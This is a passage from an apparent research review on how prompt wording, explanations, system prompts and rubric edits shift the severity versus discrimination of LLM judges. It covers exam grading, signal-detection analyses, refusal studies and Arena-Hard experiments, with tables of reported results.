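| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 | 9.37 | 15.55 | 12.92 | 20.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.66 | 5.62 | 10.33 | 26.04 | 26.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.31 | 8.46 | 23.45 | 26.04 | 26.04 |

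The sentence banning partial credit was enough by itself to make two of the three models give everyone 0. On the second exam, that sentence alone made Llama-3.1-8B give 98% of students a total of 0 and made Mistral-Small-24B give 76% of them a total of 0.

This result limits what the experiment can show about harshness. The rubric awards partial credit, but the third sentence forbids it, so a judge that obeys uses a different marking scheme, in which a nearly finished program can earn no more than an empty file. Other strict prompts also combine severity with changes to what the judge should reward. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, the strict prompt calls for precise terminology and complete steps and adds "If uncertain, lower the score", while the lenient one instructs the judge to reward effort. Of these instructions, only the one about uncertainty concerns severity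 alone.

### Three patterns of failure

Two judges with similar errors can fail in different ways, so Habibullah and colleagues checked how many of the students who got 0 on the first question still scored above 0 on the second. They did this for the strict runs of the 17 open-weight models and two Gemini models. The table gives two examples of each pattern.

| Model | MAE, neutral | MAE, strict | Students given 0 on question 1 | Of these, above 0 on question 2 | Pattern |
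|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.31 | 26.04 | 100% | 0% | Whole submissions zeroed |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 5.66 | 21.02 | 63% | 15% | Whole submissions zeroed |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 | 20.29 | 77% | 65% | One score zeroed |
| GLM-4-32B | 2.85 | 9.66 | 48% | 51% | One score zeroed |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4.32 | 11.55 | 0% | n/a | Uniform severity |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | 2.75 | 1% | 62% | Uniform severity |

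Five models gave whole submissions a zero, an extreme floor effect. Another five often gave 0 for one question but marked the rest, so a single zero could put a good student behind a weaker one. The remaining nine marked students down without giving many zeros.

When a model set one score to zero, its written explanation sometimes contradicted that score. The researchers read the explanations of two such models and found that 20% and 43% of the zeros on the first question came with explanations that itemized partial credit. In one case, both human raters gave 12 out of 12, and the model's explanation listed credit adding up to 10 points, but its score was 0.

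The cause is still unknown. The explanation may have followed the rubric while the score followed the ban on partial credit, but then removing the breakdown of points from the prompt should have reduced the conflict and the error. Instead, the error under the strict prompt rose for all five models tested, by 0.15 to 6.42 points. On the second exam, it rose clearly for two of the five and barely changed for the others.

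### Did the judges still rank the students correctly?

This question can be tested with rank correlation but not with average error. Habibullah and colleagues calculated Spearman correlations with the human marks for all 17 open-weight models under both prompts, but they report both the neutral and the strict value for only one judge, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. On the first exam, its correlation fell from 0.84 under the neutral prompt to 0.83 under the strict one, while its MAE rose from 3.34 to 5.75. On the second exam, the correlation was 0.88 under both prompts, although the judge went from marking 5.98 points too high on average to 7.83 points too low. For this judge, the instruction changed severity and almost nothing else. The largest drop in correlation on any single question was from 0.65 to 0.59.

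For the models that zeroed whole submissions, the paper gives correlations only for the strict prompt. They were −0.01 for Mistral-Small-24B, 0.19 for GLM-4-9B, 0.25 for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and 0.53 for GLM-4.5-Air. The correlation is undefined for Llama-3.1-8B because it gave every submission the same mark.

For the other models, the published errors allow a rough substitute. If we correct a judge's marks by a constant so that their average matches the raters' average, the errors that remain have a standard deviation of

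error SD = √(MAE² + s² − bias²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the absolute errors. It is roughly the width of the 95% confidence interval for the MAE, multiplied by the square root of the number of students and divided by 3.92. The resulting figures are estimates that Habibullah and colleagues do not report. For a judge that gives everyone 0, the standard deviation of the errors equals that of the human marks, about 7.1 points on the first exam and 14.4 on the second.

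Under the neutral prompt on the first exam, the judges' errors had an SD of about 4.3 for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and 3.9 for GLM-4.5-Air. Because the human marks had an SD of 7.1, each judge's Pearson correlation with the raters must have been about 0.8 or higher. The strict prompt cut the correlation to 0.25 for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and 0.53 for GLM-4.5-Air, so both judges lost much of their discrimination.

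The models with uniform severity did much better. Gemma-3-27B had an error SD of about 4.8 under both prompts, so its strict and neutral marks would be about equally accurate if each set were corrected by adding a constant. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error SD rose from 2.6 to 3.4 under the strict prompt, and adding a constant cannot reduce it. The increase does not prove that its ranking got worse, because a judge that is harsher on weak work than on strong work also has a larger error SD. Flash-Lite's error SD rose from 3.7 to 4.0 while its ranking hardly changed.

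### Why strictness helped on the second exam

On the second exam, the strict prompt increased the error of ten open-weight models and reduced that of seven. Under the neutral prompt, 15 of the 17 had marked too generously, some by more than 10 points, so a model could come closer to the human marks just by giving fewer points. On the first exam, no model had been too generous by more than 1.68 points under the neutral prompt, and the strict prompt didn't reduce any model's error.

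Habibullah and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing each model's bias under the neutral prompt with the change in its error under the strict one. The correlation was −0.73 across 16 models, leaving out Llama-3.1-8B, which again gave everyone 0. More generous models tended to improve more under the strict prompt. Some of that correlation is arithmetical, because a very generous model starts with a large error and so has more room to improve. The error SD gives a more direct test.

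| Model, second exam | MAE, neutral → strict | Bias, neutral → strict | Error SD, neutral → strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.64 → 5.42 | +10.31 → −1.67 | 6.9 → 6.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.36 → 6.79 | +9.13 → +0.09 | 8.2 → 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 8.33 → 7.61 | +6.83 → −6.25 | 7.3 → 7.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.40 → 5.18 | +3.73 → −3.39 | 5.9 → 6.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 11.12 → 5.58 | +10.44 → −1.55 | 8.7 → 7.1 |
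| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 10.10 → 6.04 | +9.52 → +3.25 | 8.0 → 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 16.41 → 9.22 | +14.89 → +2.42 | 12.8 → 11.0 |

For the first four models, the error SD did not fall. Qwen2.5-72B's error halved, but subtracting about 10 points from each of its neutral marks would have done the same. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B went from too generous to too severe by almost the same amount, so the size of their errors barely changed.

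The last three models improved by more than a constant correction can explain. They may have become better at telling students apart. Or they may have bunched their marks near the top of the scale under the neutral prompt, so that a stricter prompt spread the marks out without changing their order much. Their rank correlations would help decide between these explanations.

Even in the best of these cases, adding worked examples to the prompt worked better than asking for strictness. The researchers gave Qwen3-Coder-30B the neutral prompt with two examples per question, marked by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its MAE was 5.84, about the same as under the strict prompt, but its error SD was about 5.9 instead of 7.1. Human raters also gained more from examples than from warnings against leniency.

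### Closed models and fine-tuning

No closed model crossed the cutoff under the strict prompt on either exam. On the first exam, error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and from 3.54 to 5.17 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On the second, GPT-5.5 went from 1.23 points too generous to 1.38 points too severe, and its error hardly changed.

The lenient prompt had similar effects in the opposite direction. GPT-5.4 had marked the first exam 4.45 points too low, and the lenient prompt reduced its error from 4.69 to 2.69. On the second exam, where it had been only slightly too severe, the same prompt nearly doubled its error, from 4.30 to 8.30. Flash-Lite did worse, marking the second exam 17.80 points too high under the lenient prompt, the only time a closed model crossed the cutoff. An instruction that corrects a judge's severity on one exam can therefore increase its error on another.

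The researchers also tried to keep the strict prompt from affecting open-weight models' marks. Marking each rubric row in a separate call brought only one of four models back below the cutoff. Having the model mark the work under both prompts and then reconcile the results in a third call mostly restored the neutral marks, but required three times as many calls.

Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on about 3,900 human-marked answers from the two exams, then tested them on students who were not in the training data. On the first exam, the errors fell to between 1.75 and 2.01 points. The three harsh prompts raised a trained model's error by at most 0.32 points on either exam. Llama-3.1-8B had an error of 25.28 points under the strict prompt before training and 1.96 afterwards.

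Training also improved discrimination. Llama's marks under the neutral prompt on the first exam had a standard deviation of 2.1 points before training and between 7.3 and 7.5 afterwards, close to the 8.0 of the human marks. Error also fell sharply, so the wider spread probably reflected real differences between students. One drawback is that a trained judge largely ignores requests for severity, so a developer who wants stricter marks would have to adjust the scores or retrain the judge. Training was less effective at preventing leniency, and the lenient prompt still increased one trained model's error by 1.81 points.

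### Essays, summaries and search results

*Beyond Consensus* tested a strict role that had no such conflict with the rubric. Six models scored 600 Korean essays and 700 English summaries from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the results across the models.

| Task | Prompt | Mean score | Mean human score | RMSE | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | Plain | 3.35 | 3.49 | 0.64 | 0.504 |
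| Essays | Strict role | 2.73 | 3.49 | 0.97 | 0.499 |
| Summaries | Plain | 3.94 | 4.29 | 0.68 | 0.458 |
| Summaries | Strict role | 3.67 | 4.29 | 0.88 | 0.447 |

The RMSE (root mean square error) is like the MAE but gives large errors more weight. On the essays, the fall in the average score explains almost all of the added error, because the RMSE with the average bias removed is roughly 0.62 or 0.63 under both prompts. On the summaries, the RMSE with the bias removed rises slightly, from about 0.59 to 0.64. The comparison may understate the effect on the summaries because the plain prompt already included the words "strict and consistent evaluator". There is no sign on either task that the strict role improved the ranking.

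In the same experiment, a strict judge and a lenient one discussed their scores over several rounds. Their final average was well below the midpoint between the scores the two roles gave alone, and the correlation with human scores fell to 0.42 on the essays and 0.41 on the summaries. When both judges had the neutral role, the final averages stayed much closer to a single judge's, although the correlation on the essays still fell to 0.45.

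Severity is easier to correct when a developer combines judges' scores with a formula fitted to reference scores. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) simulated overly critical judges by lowering scores without changing their order. Across this and four other distortions, the R² for predicting simulated human preferences fell by up to 40% with a plain average of ten judges' scores but stayed fairly stable with formulas learned from data.

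A prompt can also change severity without asking for it. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that more detailed judge prompts made verdicts stricter at similar accuracy. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, changed only the tone around a fixed rubric. Eight judges scored how relevant passages were to search queries, from 0 to 3, under prompts that ranged from rude to extremely deferential. For each judge and tone, the researchers calculated

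A = |Δ + D| − |Δ|

Δ is the judge's average score under the neutral tone minus the human average, and D is the change in the judge's average under the new tone. A is negative when the new tone moves the judge's average closer to the human average. If severity explains the changes in agreement, kappa should rise when A is negative and fall when it is positive. Zhang and Li calculated A on half of the queries and the change in kappa on the other half, then swapped the halves, so that using the same scores for both figures would not create a link between them. The rank correlation between A and the change in kappa was −0.68 for the seven judges in this analysis.

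The clearest case was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored passages 0.54 points above the human average under the neutral tone. Both the rudest and the most deferential prompts made it stricter and raised its kappa by about 0.05. Yet across all the judges, no tone changed the average NDCG@10 by more than 0.011. This metric measures how well the ten top-ranked passages match the human labels. The order of the passages did change, in one case considerably, but its quality stayed about the same. The rude prompts also discouraged explanations, so they did not test tone alone.

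### The case for harshness

Telling a judge to be harsh is reasonable when its scores bunch near the top of the scale. On a five-point scale, raising the threshold for a 5 can make the scores more useful even if the judge's underlying discrimination stays the same.

In the graded response model, a judge with a discrimination of 2 might score two answers whose qualities are 1 and 2. If its threshold for a 5 is −1, it gives the first answer a 5 in 98% of cases and the second in nearly 100%. If a stricter prompt raises the threshold to 1.5, these figures become 27% and 73%. The judge separates these two answers better only because its threshold now lies between them. If the threshold keeps rising, the difference between the two percentages disappears again.

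This may be what happened in Overton's experiment at the University of Idaho, where adding three lines about harshness spread out the judge's scores. Overton had already written in the original prompt that evaluations "should be very critical", but the scores still bunched near the top. The new lines repeated the demand at the beginning, middle and end of the prompt, so the repetition may have mattered as much as the word "harsh".

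Without independent grades, Overton could test only whether the scores under the two prompts differed. They did, but they would also differ if the judge had only become more severe. One of his statistics, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. For each of the four models, it matches the fall in the average score to within about 0.003 points. The scores therefore moved almost entirely downwards, and the distance adds nothing to what the averages show.

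Overton could still use the individual scores to test the one benefit that harshness should have if the argument for it is right. People would compare pairs of explanations that both received a 5 under the original prompt, and Overton would check whether the harsh prompt gave a higher score to the one people judged better.

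## Signal-detection experiments on LLM accept-or-reject decisions

The exam experiments compared marks. Other researchers have had language models give yes-or-no verdicts on items with known answers, which lets them estimate sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) directly. Most kept the items fixed and changed the context, such as an explanation or a system prompt. The criterion usually moved more than sensitivity. But sensitivity is harder to estimate, few of the experiments asked a judge to be strict, and none used the verdicts as rewards.

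The papers also use different sign conventions for c. Some count rejecting an answer, flagging an error or refusing a request as the positive response, which gives a severe judge a negative c. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of c and leaves d′ unchanged. In all values below, a positive c means a severe judge.

### Answers that come with an account of the work

AI agents often describe how they reached an answer, and developers worry that a confident description will make a judge overlook errors. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* with 19 restaurant recommendations. A user asked for a restaurant that met several criteria, such as price, food and service. The judge saw the candidate restaurants, excerpts from reviews and an assistant's recommendation, which either met every criterion or violated one. When there was a violation, the excerpts always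 included a review that revealed it. Five models judged every recommendation three times in each condition, producing 4,551 usable verdicts.

The recommendation and the reviews stayed the same across versions, while the account of the work grew. The first version had no account, the second had a four-step summary, and the third had a statement for each criterion that it was satisfied. The fourth added a claim to have re-examined one criterion. For incorrect recommendations, this was the violated criterion, so the claim was false.

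The judges rejected at least 99% of the incorrect recommendations under every version of the account, and in 98% of those rejections they named the criterion that was violated. But they also rejected more of the correct recommendations as the account became more detailed.

| Judge | Correct recommendations rejected, unlabeled reviews | Correct recommendations rejected, labeled reviews |
|---|---|---|
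| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |

Each arrow runs from no account to the version with the extra claim. The labels named the restaurant that each review described. Without them, a judge could read that somebody had paid $80 for a bad meal but not where, so it had some reason to reject the recommendation. The judge cited the missing name in about 60% of the wrongful rejections without labels. With labels, that reason disappeared, and the odds of a wrongful rejection fell by about two thirds.

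Labels lowered the rate of wrongful rejection, but the rate still rose as the account became more detailed. In about half of the remaining wrongful rejections, the judge counted a criterion as failed because no review positively confirmed it.

The other two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, changed little. Without labels, their wrongful rejection rates rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. With labels, there was no significant rise. Both models come from the same developer and differ from the other three in many ways, so the experiment can't show why they changed less.

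It is also unclear what the judges were reacting to. Most of the increase came between the summary and the criterion-by-criterion version, and the extra claim produced no further increase. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that claims of checking matter more than length. But the third version was both longer than the second and made more such claims, so comparing those two versions cannot separate the effects.

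### Estimating d′ when no bad answer passes

Chen and colleagues pooled the five judges' verdicts on unlabeled reviews and estimated that c rose from 0.94 with no account to 1.59 with the criterion-by-criterion account, while d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.66. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. They conclude that the judges became more suspicious but no less able to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. The increase in suspicion is well supported, but the claim about ability depends on an estimate of d′ that is unreliable when judges accept almost no incorrect recommendations.

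Chen and colleagues keep d′ finite in such cases with the log-linear correction, which adds half a pass to each count and one verdict to each total. Each judge gave 57 verdicts on incorrect recommendations per condition, three for each task. If a judge passed none of them, its corrected F is 0.5/58, or 0.9%, and its z(F) is −2.38, a value determined only by the number of verdicts.

The effect is clearest in individual judges. Chen and colleagues report the criterion c and the wrongful rejections for two judges, and the other figures in this table follow from those values.

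| Judge and account, unlabeled reviews | Correct passed | Incorrect passed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B, none | 42% | 0% | 2.2 | 1.29 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, with extra claim | 4% | 0% | 0.7 | 2.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B, none | 63% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 27B, with extra claim | 42% | 0% | 2.2 | 1.29 |

Neither the sharp drop in Qwen's measured sensitivity nor the slight rise in Gemma's can be relied on. Qwen would have passed fewer than one incorrect recommendation in 20,000 if its true d′ had stayed at 2.2 while its criterion rose, and about one in 130 if its d′ had fallen to 0.7. In either case, a test with 57 verdicts will often show no incorrect recommendations passed.

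The pooled figures have the same weakness. About four of 285 incorrect recommendations passed when there was no account, and none passed with the criterion-by-criterion account. The pooled d′ rose because this difference of about four verdicts moved z(F) enough to outweigh the large rise in wrongful rejections.

A better test would include errors that the judges sometimes miss. It could also use a graded score to plot an ROC curve, which does not depend on a single cutoff. The confidence rating from 0 to 100 that the judges gave with each verdict could serve as that score. This might not help much for Qwen, because its average confidence was 94.4 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

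The uncertainty about d′ matters little to a developer who uses only the verdict. With the fullest account, Qwen rejected all the incorrect recommendations and 96% of the correct ones, so its verdicts carried almost no information. Across all five judges, Chen and colleagues calculate that the detailed account would be worth using only if a missed error were about fifteen times as bad as a wrongful rejection. This estimate depends on the same four missed errors, so the true figure could be quite different.

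### Explanations that make judges lenient

An explanation can also shift the criterion the other way. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge answers to questions about medical images, charts and photographs. The main set had 84 correct and 96 incorrect answers, and the judges saw each answer alone or with an explanation supporting it.

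Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42% of the incorrect answers and 23% of the correct ones. A plain justification reduced these shares to 30% and 13%. Average c fell by 0.39, while average d′ rose by less than 0.1, which could be due to chance. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect as plain ones.

The average change in d′ was small, but some judges changed much more. When the explanation was a step-by-step rationale, the reported rejection rates imply that d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.8 for Gemma 3 27B and fell from about 0.7 to 0.4 for InternVL3.5-8B. These estimates are noisy because there were fewer than 100 answers of each kind, but they show how gains for some judges and losses for others can produce an average near zero.

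Explanations made these judges lenient, while the accounts in the restaurant experiment made judges severe. One possible reason is that the explanations gave reasons for the particular answer, whereas the restaurant accounts mostly asserted that somebody had checked. The control conditions fit this idea. An explanation taken from a different question made all 14 judges more severe, raising c by 0.95 on average.

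Cai and colleagues also ran one of the few tests in this literature that directly asked judges to be cautious. They told ten judges to decide conservatively when the answers came with persuasive arguments. On average, rejections of incorrect answers rose by a quarter compared with the arguments alone. The increase was 23 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B, but InternVL3.5-8B rejected slightly fewer incorrect answers than before. Average acceptance of correct answers was 11% higher than with no explanation. Because the two averages have different baselines, they can't be used to work out how many correct answers the judges rejected because of the instruction, or to separate better discrimination from greater severity.

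### Why a change in d′ is harder to detect

Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had three models check mathematical solutions for errors. In some runs, the conversation already contained an exchange in which the model had checked a different solution and then corrected it. With this exchange in context, the models' rejection rate for correct solutions was 3 to 12 percentage points lower than with an unrelated exchange of the same length. The effect appeared in all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording.

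Compared with no earlier exchange, c fell in all 15 combinations. After a correction for multiple tests, 13 of these changes remained significant, but none of the changes in d′ did. Mazaheri and Mazaheri point out that their test for d′ was only half as sensitive as their test for c, so this result does not show that d′ stayed the same. The formula for d′ is the difference between z(H) and z(F), while c is half their sum with the sign reversed. If the two rates come from independent sets of answers, the standard error of d′ is exactly twice that of c, so a change in d′ must be twice as large as a change in c to reach significance. Because d′ rose slightly in 13 of the 15 combinations, a modest improvement is possible.

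The same arithmetic applies to any experiment that estimates H and F from separate answers. Counting significant results tends to make the criterion look more changeable than sensitivity, even if both changed by the same amount.

Before the main experiment, the researchers also explicitly asked the models to be strict or lenient. Asking for strictness raised wrongful rejections by 12 percentage points in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Asking for leniency had no clear effect on that model but lowered wrongful rejections by 14 points in Ministral-3-14B. Two Gemma models responded to neither request. The researchers used only correct solutions, so these figures show changes in how often the models reject good work but cannot measure changes in d′.

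### System prompts and refusals

The largest experiment on prompt wording concerns refusals. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models harmful and harmless requests under 72 system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's message). The requests came from HarmBench, which are all harmful, and XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that sound dangerous. The prompts belonged to eight families with different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. Each family had a vague version, an explicit version and an explicit version with a rule for uncertain cases.

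The models were deciding whether to help a user, which is different from grading an answer. If refusing a request corresponds to failing an answer, a positive c means the model refuses readily.

| System prompt | c | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | −0.51 | 2.36 |
| Explicit | −0.44 | 2.35 |
| Explicit, with a rule for uncertain cases | −0.36 | 2.41 |

Clearer instructions made the models refuse more readily, but the differences in discrimination (d′) were small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that a more explicit prompt won't necessarily make an LLM judge more discriminating, although the result may not hold for grading.

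The prompt's priority also affected c, which averaged −0.55 under prompts that favoured answering and −0.30 under prompts that favoured refusal. All 13 models shifted in that direction. The prompts also affected d′, which was 2.46 under the prompts that favoured answering and 2.25 under those that asked for evidence, a gap nearly as large as the 0.25 gap in c. The prompt family explained far more of the variation in c than in d′ (partial η² of 0.29 against 0.08), but partial η² compares an effect with the noise around it, and d′ is the noisier estimate. The evidence that c shifted more consistently than d′ is therefore stronger than the evidence that it shifted much further.

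The results are also complicated by the researchers' decision to count every response other than a refusal as compliance, including a clarifying question or a safe alternative to a harmful request. This would lower the d′ of a model that recognized a dangerous request and offered safe help instead. A small language model classified the responses, and its final labels matched those of one human rater in 69% of 105 cases.

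Ten of the models received all 850 requests. The three strongest, including GPT-6 Astra, received at most 30 each because of the cost. Gupta and Tanwisuth repeated the analysis on the 28 requests that all 13 models had seen, only eight of them unsafe, and again found larger effects on c. But with so few requests, the values of d′ for the three strongest models depend heavily on which requests the researchers chose.

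### Base rates and the order of the options

If signal detection theory describes these verdicts well, some changes should move only the criterion. For instance, telling people that most items belong to one category makes them choose that category more often without giving them any new information about any individual item.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this on six open-weight model families. The models read German chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries and judged whether a human or an AI had written each. In the prompt, Laubrock told the models either that 20% of the texts came from an AI or that 80% did. Neither answer is severe or lenient, so only the size of the change in c matters here. This task, too, does not test judgments of quality.

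To measure sensitivity, Laubrock did not rely on the verdicts. He took the probability that the model gave to each of the two answers, used the log of their ratio as a graded score, and calculated

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

This works even if a model answers "human" for every text, because the score can still be higher for some texts than for others. Perfect ordering gives an AUC of 1 and an infinite d′, so he capped the AUC at a value that depends on the number of texts. With 100 texts in each class, the highest possible d′ is 3.64.

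| Change to the prompt | Average change in c | Average change in d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Stated share of AI texts, 20% to 80% | 1.19 | 0.14 |
| Order of the two answer options | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Adding a sentence about the share | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The averages ignore the direction of each change. Raising the stated share moved c towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, c didn't move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer under both prompts. The changes in d′ had no consistent direction, but the confidence interval excluded zero in 28 comparisons, so they were not all noise. In the 14 comparisons where the verdicts varied under both prompts, c moved reliably in all 14 and d′ in three.

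The theory therefore holds approximately, but this is less impressive than it looks because many of the models were close to guessing and had little sensitivity to lose. The option-order result is the most useful one for a developer comparing two judge prompts, because listing "correct" before "incorrect" in one prompt and after it in the other could by itself shift the judge's severity.

### Changes that affect both

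Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next word. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 shifted the criterion but also increased the AUC by 0.07 to 0.15 in all six combinations of model and question set. This contradicted Cacioli's prediction, made before collecting data, that temperature would move only the criterion over its normal range.

The models had not become more knowledgeable, and one model's share of right answers fell from 59% to 34%. The AUC here concerned the models' confidence in their own answers, and a higher temperature changed those answers. An LLM judge scores finished answers from another source, so this cause does not apply to it. But a judge that writes out its reasoning before the verdict may reason differently at another temperature, which could change its discrimination.

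In an exploratory test on two small models, Cacioli also used a system prompt to ask for caution. The prompt affected sensitivity more than the criterion, reducing sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25 and moving the criterion by at most 0.11.

Dong and colleagues came closer to separating threshold from sensitivity by changing the models instead of the prompts. They added a fixed vector to a model's internal activations, which made it more willing to say that using a tool was wise, then trained an unmodified copy to imitate the modified model. Four models trained this way said yes to tools that offered less help. In one, the threshold fell from 2.33 to −2.11 on a scale from −3 to 3. The four models' sensitivity did not change significantly, and for two of them the data were precise enough to rule out all but a small change.

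Training the same models on the correct answers increased their sensitivity, moved their criterion close to the correct cutoff, and raised accuracy on new questions by 17 to 24 percentage points. The models also became more willing to say yes on all six other benchmarks the researchers tried, but their sensitivity did not improve consistently on those benchmarks.

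## Experiments that change rubric wording, content and rating scale

Developers usually edit a judge prompt for reasons other than severity, such as to correct a typo, reword an instruction, replace a 10-point scale with a 5-point one, or split a vague criterion into several precise ones. An edit that keeps the meaning should not change a good judge's scores, but an edit to the criteria could make the judge better or worse at telling answers apart.

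Many experiments on rubric edits count flips, the answers whose score or verdict changes between two prompts. This count combines changes in severity with changes in discrimination. If a new wording takes one point off each of ten answers, all ten flip but their order stays the same. Only two flip if the wording swaps the scores of the best and worst answers, even though scoring the worst answer above the best is a serious mistake.

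### Typos, line breaks and synonyms

Choi and colleagues, who used the graded response model to study judges, tested the smallest edits. They made three variants of each judge prompt by misspelling five important words, adding three line breaks, or replacing five verbs or adjectives with synonyms. Seven language models then scored summaries, dialogue, chatbot answers and generated images using the original prompts and all three variants.

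Choi and colleagues describe each judge with two statistics. For the first, they take the answers that share a score under one version of the prompt, calculate how much the estimated qualities (θ) of those answers vary, and average the result over the scores. If V is that average,

C_V = standard deviation of V across versions / mean of V across versions

The second statistic is marginal reliability:

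ρ = variance of the estimated qualities / (that variance + average squared uncertainty of the estimates)

They consider a judge acceptable if C_V is at most 0.10 and ρ is at least 0.70.

Neither statistic is designed to detect a change in severity. If swapping in a synonym lowers every score by one point and no answer hits the bottom of the scale, answers that shared a score still do, so V stays the same and C_V is 0. The statistics also don't show whether the judge is right, since θ here is only what four nearly identical prompts have in common.

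On the text tasks, most values of C_V were below 0.3, and no judge met both standards on every criterion. On the image tasks, C_V ranged from 0.16 to 1.32 and ρ from 0.80 to 0.96, higher than on most text tasks. Yet the judges' image scores barely correlated with human scores, so a judge can look highly reliable by ρ even when its scores don't reflect what people consider a good image.

Choi and colleagues also tried larger edits on the dialogue task. Averaged over the seven judges and three criteria, more detailed instructions lowered C_V from 0.23 to 0.17 but left ρ at about 0.8. Moving from a 3-point to a 5-point scale raised ρ to 0.93, and a 7-point scale did not raise it further. The gain from the 5-point scale need not mean better judging, because each score on a finer scale carries more information about θ, which tends to raise ρ even if θ is no closer to real quality.

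They also compared the θ values estimated from a judge's scores with those from human scores, and interpreted a large distance between the two distributions as possible leniency or strictness. That interpretation is doubtful because their model assumes that both distributions centre on 0, so a uniform difference in severity would mostly move the thresholds.

### Rewording the whole instruction

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how often rewording an instruction changes a judge's decision. The researchers gave 880 items to 25 judges under pairs of instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Each judge saw every item four times, twice under each wording. The researchers calculated the share of items that received the same decision under both wordings, then subtracted the share that received the same decision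 when they repeated one wording.

This correction is needed because judges can give different answers to the same prompt, but it fails when they do so too often. One judge seemed less sensitive to wording inside an agent program than when called directly, but only because its self-agreement had fallen sharply. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret results for judges with self-agreement below 90%.

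Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The largest drop, about three times the next, came when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. Agreement here counts only whether judgments stayed the same, so a judge that is wrong about every item can still get a perfect score by repeating its answers under both wordings. When a judge chooses the better of two texts, marking both down equally changes nothing, so a flip reflects a change in the comparison or in the judge's preference for one position, whereas a slight change in severity can flip many scores when it rates a single summary. The result for coherence is therefore what we would expect if rewording mostly moved the thresholds between scores. But coherence remained the least stable task even when the researchers reduced its five scores to two, so the number of scores cannot fully explain the result.

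Rewording can easily change an instruction's meaning. In an earlier version of the benchmark, one factuality instruction was worded as the opposite question, which inflated the disagreement for every judge, and the researchers withdrew it.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, add a comparison with human scores. They ran five models under five wordings of each judge prompt on 12 datasets, treated the wordings as five raters, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. Kappa was 0.89 when a judge was given the same prompt repeatedly and 0.80 when people worked from the reworded instructions. When judges worked from reworded prompts, it was 0.24 in the paper's headline figure and about 0.40 in its breakdown by type of judgment.

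Despite these flips, the judges' correlation with human scores barely changed. On the three datasets with human scores, the best wording beat the standard one by at most 0.02. The wordings must still have changed the order of the answers as well as the severity of the scores, because averaging the scores from all five wordings raised the correlation from 0.42 to 0.54 on one dataset, from 0.47 to 0.55 on another and from 0.49 to 0.54 on the third. Averaging could not have helped if the five sets of scores had differed only by a constant. Their errors must have partly cancelled out. If all five wordings were about equally good, these gains imply that their scores correlated with one another at roughly 0.5 to 0.8.

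Subasic and colleagues instead recommend keeping a score only if more than half of the wordings agree on it. This rule's correlations were higher still, between 0.55 and 0.63. However, it gives no score to answers without a majority, which are probably the harder ones, so the comparison with averaging is not fair.

The study also checked whether rewording changes which of four models comes out best. A change in severity that affects all answers equally cannot do this. For correctness on a question-answering dataset, the rankings under different wordings had an average Kendall's tau of only 0.18, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. For a general quality score from 1 to 10 on everyday dialogue, the ranking never changed. Yet average kappa was higher for correctness (0.47) than for general quality (0.28). Rewording that flips more judgments therefore doesn't necessarily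 change the ranking of models more.

### Arena-Hard and the cancelling of flips

Arena-Hard is a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' answers to difficult tasks. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) kept the answers to 500 coding and mathematics tasks fixed and varied the instructions to the judge, GPT-4.1. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and Yorke counted the combined result as a win, a tie or a loss. An aggregate score of 50 means that the two models are equal.

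| Change to the instructions | Change in aggregate score | Outcomes changed | Excess over reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (rerun) | About 1 point | 21.2% | n/a |
| Description of the judge's job as coding assistance | +0.47 | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy put before other criteria | −0.49 | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Verdict only, without reasoning | −4.09 | 41.6% | 28.2 points |

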